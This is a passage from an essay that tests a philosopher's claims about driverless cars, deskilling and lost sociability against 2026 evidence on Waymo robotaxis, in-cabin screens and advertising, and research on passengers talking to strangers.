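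Ferdman would not help Crawford defend driving, since she thinks the inside of a car provides little stimulation whether or not the person in it drives. Crawford thinks a driver uses her body and mind in a way that a passenger does not. He also expects technology companies to fill the passenger's free time with entertainment, so he and Ferdman share a worry about screens. If the passenger switched the screen off and read a novel, Ferdman would have little left to object to, but Crawford would still think the passenger had lost something by giving up driving.

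### Skills and capacities

Ferdman's later *AI deskilling is a structural problem* helps explain this disagreement by distinguishing particular skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, from core human capacities, such as knowing, creating, forming relationships and using willpower. People have always lost skills as technology changed, and this may do no harm if it frees them to develop others, but losing a core capacity is always worrying.

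Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" when they give people few opportunities to develop their capacities, or encourage them to develop those capacities only shallowly. Automation can create such surroundings if it takes over an activity and discourages people from finding other ways to practise the capacities it involved. But she accepts that automation can free people from drudgery, and gives the washing machine as an example.

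Ferdman does not apply the distinction to driving, but by that distinction driving seems to be a skill, and losing it need not be harmful. A former driver who can no longer parallel park can still make judgements and cooperate with strangers if she does these things elsewhere. Crawford would have to show that driving develops a core capacity that people could not easily develop in other ways.

Ferdman's account of how people acquire skills does give him some support. She thinks skilled people control what they are doing and adjust it as they go, and that learning a skill takes long practice and usually a mentor. Many teenagers learn to drive this way, with a parent in the passenger seat. By this account, driving and being driven differ more than she allowed when she grouped them together in 2021. But she also thinks people develop their social capacities best when they can see and hear one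 another, which is difficult for drivers in separate cars.

Ferdman's warning that automation can have a cumulative effect may be the best support for Crawford's case. She worries about a life in which machines take over writing, planning, navigation and many other everyday activities. Each change might be harmless by itself, but together they could leave people with too few occasions to use their capacities. She discusses navigation first as a skill and later as one of the activities whose automation could add up, and driving could plausibly be treated both ways too.

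Ferdman does not say how much automation would be too much, or which activities people should keep doing themselves. If they have to keep some, driving is a poor choice, because it kills people. Planning one's own day or cooking dinner also takes judgement and practice, but puts hardly anyone else in danger.

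## What the evidence says about riding alone, attention and contact with others

Ferdman wrote about a future nobody had seen. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo's service covered 14 cities in September. A hired fleet in parts of 14 cities is weak evidence about a whole transport system, but it shows what one company and its passengers have chosen so far.

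### Whether people ride alone

Ferdman bases her expectation that people would ride alone on three studies. Bruce Schaller's *Can sharing a ride make for less traffic?* (2021) found that Uber and Lyft increase the total distance cars drive. People who had previously driven tended to choose private rides for speed, reliability, comfort and privacy, while pooled rides mainly attracted people who would otherwise have used public transport or another sustainable form of travel. Khaloei and colleagues (2021) found that commuters might prefer solo driverless rides to pooled ones. Ferdman also draws on Wang and Akar (2019) to suggest that people who drive to work alone would keep travelling alone in driverless cars.

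Schaller's evidence is the best of the three, because the other two concern cars that almost nobody had ridden in at the time. His finding about pooled rides gives reason to doubt that sharing would solve Ferdman's problem. If people switch from the bus to a pooled car, they ride with fewer strangers than before.

People can also take a private ride together, and a couple on their way to dinner can talk all the way there. In *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (2019), Alejandro Henao and Wesley Marshall report on 416 rides that Henao gave as an Uber and Lyft driver around Denver. The rides averaged 1.4 passengers, so at least 60 percent of them had only one. This supports Ferdman's premise, though the data come from one driver in one city.

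Robotaxis are still a small part of transport. Waymo provided about 400,000 paid rides a week in February, according to Claims Journal (*Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026), and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, expected more than a million by the end of the year. By the end of July it was providing about 500,000 a week with more than 3,000 cars, according to the Chinese technology site IT168 (钟, *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手，三屏动态协同重塑乘车体验*, 2026).

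In California, Hubbard counts 1.53 million driverless Waymo rides in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Weekly rides reached about 330,000 in April, fell to about 288,000 in July and August after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and then rose to 357,000. September's total is about one ride a day for every 770 Californians. Ferdman's premise that solo driverless rides could come to dominate transport is therefore still a guess, even if most of today's passengers are alone.

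The share of Waymo's miles in California with no passenger on board rose from 41.1 percent in the second quarter to 47.9 percent in the third. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may be moving cars into new areas. Henao and Marshall estimated that at least 41 percent of ordinary ride-hailing miles were also empty. Empty miles matter to a city deciding what to charge, because they affect congestion, but they are not relevant to Ferdman's argument about passengers.

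Most robotaxis can carry more than one passenger. Waymo's new van, the Ojai, has four seats, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026). Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, reports that it opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August. Amazon's Zoox seats four passengers face to face. Tesla's Cybercab has only two seats, and it was in six cities in Texas and Florida by September, according to MediaPost's *Tesla Launches Cybercab In Lowkey, Unstreamed Event* (2026).

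Spare seats do little for sociability if the company never fills them. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes the Ojai as a "living room on wheels" that riders can customise, and does not mention picking up strangers going the same way.

Some cities have tried to make sharing cheaper. Since January 2020, San Francisco has taxed private ride-hail trips at 3.25 percent of the fare and shared ones at 1.5 percent. On a $20 fare the difference is 35 cents, which is unlikely to persuade anyone to ride with a stranger. Chicago introduced a bigger difference that same month, up to $1.75 a trip downtown. But Uber and Lyft suspended pooled rides in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Lyft dropped them in 2023, so neither tax was properly tested. It is still unclear whether a larger charge would change people's habits.

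### Whether companies sell passengers' attention

Ferdman cites two forecasts to show how much money might be at stake. A 2016 McKinsey report predicted that car data could be worth $450 billion to $750 billion worldwide by 2030. Another industry report, from 2018, predicted that driverless cars would bring in $2.3 trillion in the United States by 2030, 70 percent of it from selling experiences to passengers.

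The larger forecast now looks implausible. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo provides about 26 million rides a year, and it would have to take in about $88,000 per ride to make $2.3 trillion. Even with a hundred times as many rides, it would need nearly $900 per ride. McKinsey's figure is harder to check this way because it covers every use of car data, including maintenance and insurance, and includes cars that people drive themselves. Ferdman's argument depends on companies earning enough from passengers' attention to want more of it, not on either forecast being right.

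Waymo's cabin is fairly restrained. The Ojai has three large screens that change depending on where people sit, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls on the nearest screen, while the other two may show trip progress or an "ambient media player". A setting called Calm Mode dims the passenger's screen and shows only the most basic trip information.

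The van also has an AI assistant, Google's Gemini, which stays inactive until the passenger presses a button, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). Passengers can use it to ask the car to pull over, but it does not control the route. Ferdman imagined companies choosing content and even routes to suit each passenger, on platforms designed to be addictive. Waymo's announcements of the new cabin do not describe anything like this or mention advertising.

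But Waymo's privacy policy, updated in August, allows for advertising (Waymo, 2026). Under the policy, the company records video inside the car during trips, but records sound only when a passenger calls support or turns on the microphones. It also collects data on how passengers use the screens. It may use what it learns to personalise "any ads or other information you see", and in some cases may disclose personal information to help tailor advertisements. Residents of some American states can opt out of targeted advertising. Waymo promises not to give Google passengers' personal information for Google's own use, with some exceptions, such as when the passenger consents.

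In April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased privacy page in which Waymo said it might use interior camera data, tied to passengers' identities, to train generative AI and personalise advertisements. Waymo responded that it had "no plans" to use customer data to sell advertisements, as Burnett reports in *Waymo denies it will use in-vehicle camera data to sell ads*. PYMNTS also covered the response in *Waymo Denies Plan to Use Robotaxis’ Interior Cameras to Personalize Ads*. Those plans could change, though, and Waymo has good reason to keep advertisements off its screens while it is still trying to attract passengers.

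Ferdman's 2020 prediction that companies would sell an escape from personalised content has not come true at Waymo either. Premier, the subscription Waymo launched in June (Waymo 2026), costs $29.99 a month and does not include Calm Mode among its benefits. Members get priority pickups, early access to new cities, up to five free cancellations a month and at least 10 percent credit on every ride, so the credit alone covers the fee for anyone who spends about $300 a month. Premier raises a different worry about fairness, because members are picked up sooner and everyone else presumably waits a little longer.

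The Ojai's screens also weaken one of Ferdman's reasons for expecting solo rides. She thinks the attention economy favours solo rides because bus passengers have to share screens. If a van can show different things to people in different seats, a company could target several passengers at once, and might earn more from a full van than from a lone passenger. Pooled rides would then give people company without protecting them from advertisers. Companies can also advertise to passengers without replacing the driver. New York's taxis have had back-seat screens with advertisements for years.

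So Waymo's practice in 2026 gives little support to the premise of Ferdman's reply about reading. It does not refute her, because she was describing what companies might do if nobody regulated them, and Waymo's privacy policy would allow some of it.

### Which trips robotaxis replace

The evidence on how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled is limited and indirect. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. If Waymo is the cause, many of its passengers used to take Uber or Lyft. But drivers' earnings may have fallen for other reasons, and earnings data cannot show how many Waymo passengers used to walk or take the bus.

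Ordinary ride-hailing gives a rough idea of what robotaxi rides replace. Henao asked his passengers in Denver how they would have travelled without ride-hailing. About a third would have walked, cycled or taken public transport, and about one in eight would not have made the trip. If robotaxis attract similar people, Ferdman's contrast with walking and cycling applies to a substantial minority of rides. It may apply indirectly to some other rides, because a passenger who switches from Uber to Waymo may have given up the bus for Uber years ago.

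For passengers who would otherwise have stayed at home, a robotaxi can increase contact with others. A woman who takes one to a party she would have missed has a dull ride but gains an evening with other people. The ride is probably short, since the average trip with a passenger on board is 4.25 miles by Hubbard's figures, which might take twenty minutes in city traffic. That is long enough to matter to someone who does it twice a day, but many people hire a robotaxi only occasionally, and Ferdman's argument depends on the effects building up. This part of her argument can't be settled without better data on who the passengers are and how often they ride.

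### What passengers do and what they learn

Train journeys give some idea of how people spend their time when they do not have to drive. *The use of travel time by rail passengers in Great Britain* (2007), by Glenn Lyons, Juliet Jain and David Holley, is based on a 2004 survey of about 26,000 passengers. Roughly a third spent most of the journey reading for pleasure, while others mainly worked or looked out of the window. Far fewer spent most of it talking to other passengers.

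This suggests that Ferdman is too pessimistic about whether people will read when nothing more tempting is available. But hardly anyone had a smartphone in 2004, so the survey does not show what people would do now, on a train or in a robotaxi. Cars are also worse places to read than trains, because looking down at a page in a moving car makes many people feel sick. Nausea might also put them off watching videos, and they may just look out of the window instead.

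People who look out of the window may still learn little about the city. In *Accessibility and Cognition* (2010), Andrew Mondschein, Evelyn Blumenberg and Brian Taylor surveyed people in Los Angeles about where things were. People who found their own way, by walking or driving, tended to know the city's layout better than people who let someone else do it, such as car passengers and bus riders.

The survey supports Ferdman's claim that a passenger learns less than a pedestrian, but it also suggests that drivers learn more than passengers. That is a problem for her decision to class driving with riding in a driverless car, and it gives Crawford some evidence that driving exercises the mind. The survey doesn't support the case for the bus either. It shows only a correlation, and car owners differ from other people in many other ways. Drivers who now follow directions from a phone may also have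 lost much of their advantage.

A passenger might make up some of the difference by asking questions. Waymo suggests asking Gemini about the history of a monument the car is passing. A good answer could connect what she sees with why it is there, which is the kind of understanding Hurka values. A pedestrian with a phone can do the same and can also stop to look.

### Talking to strangers

Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder's *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014) reports the best-known experiments on talking to strangers while travelling. They randomly assigned train and bus commuters in the Chicago area to start a conversation with a stranger, sit in solitude, or do whatever they normally did. The commuters who talked to a stranger had a more pleasant journey than those who sat in solitude, and felt no less productive. Other commuters, who only imagined these journeys, predicted the opposite,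 partly because they underestimated how willing other people were to talk.

These results give even a hedonist some reason to take Ferdman's worry seriously. If people misjudge how much they would enjoy company, the popularity of private rides does not show that such rides make them happier. But Epley and Schroeder measured how people felt about a single journey, and Ferdman cares about patience and moral understanding, which take much longer to develop. The experimenters also had to tell people to talk. Commuters usually ignore one another, so many people who switch from the bus to a robotaxi would not be giving up any conversations.

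Epley and Schroeder also studied taxi passengers, who enjoyed the ride more when they talked to the driver. Ferdman does not discuss how robotaxis remove that driver. Someone who takes a taxi by herself has the driver for company, and he may come from another country or live on far less money than she does. She might never otherwise talk to him. If robotaxis mostly replace taxis and Ubers, losing this contact could be the main way they reduce sociability, which would strengthen Ferdman's case.

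Many passengers see riding alone as a gain. Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, recommends driverless cabs to introverts who would rather not talk during the ride. A woman in Phoenix who never got a driving licence and takes a Waymo to the office every day says she is "not obligated to talk to someone that I don't want to talk to". Waymo quotes her in its announcement of Premier, so she is not a randomly selected passenger. By Ferdman's standards, her preference is part of the problem, because people learn patience in conversations they would sometimes rather leave.

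That is harsh on someone who is afraid of the driver. *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis* (Chemello, 2026) describes a campaign that presents the cars as safer for women. The campaign made Chemello queasy, but the fear it appeals to is real. A woman who makes polite conversation because she is alone at night in a stranger's car learns little about friendship from it. If she feels safe enough in a robotaxi to go out instead of staying in, she may see more of other people.

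Waymo describes Gemini as being "like a helpful passenger", but talking to it cannot replace the practice in patience that Ferdman thinks riders get from talking to a driver. A rider can end a conversation with Gemini whenever she is bored, without being rude to anyone, so she gets no more of that practice than she would from scrolling through social media.
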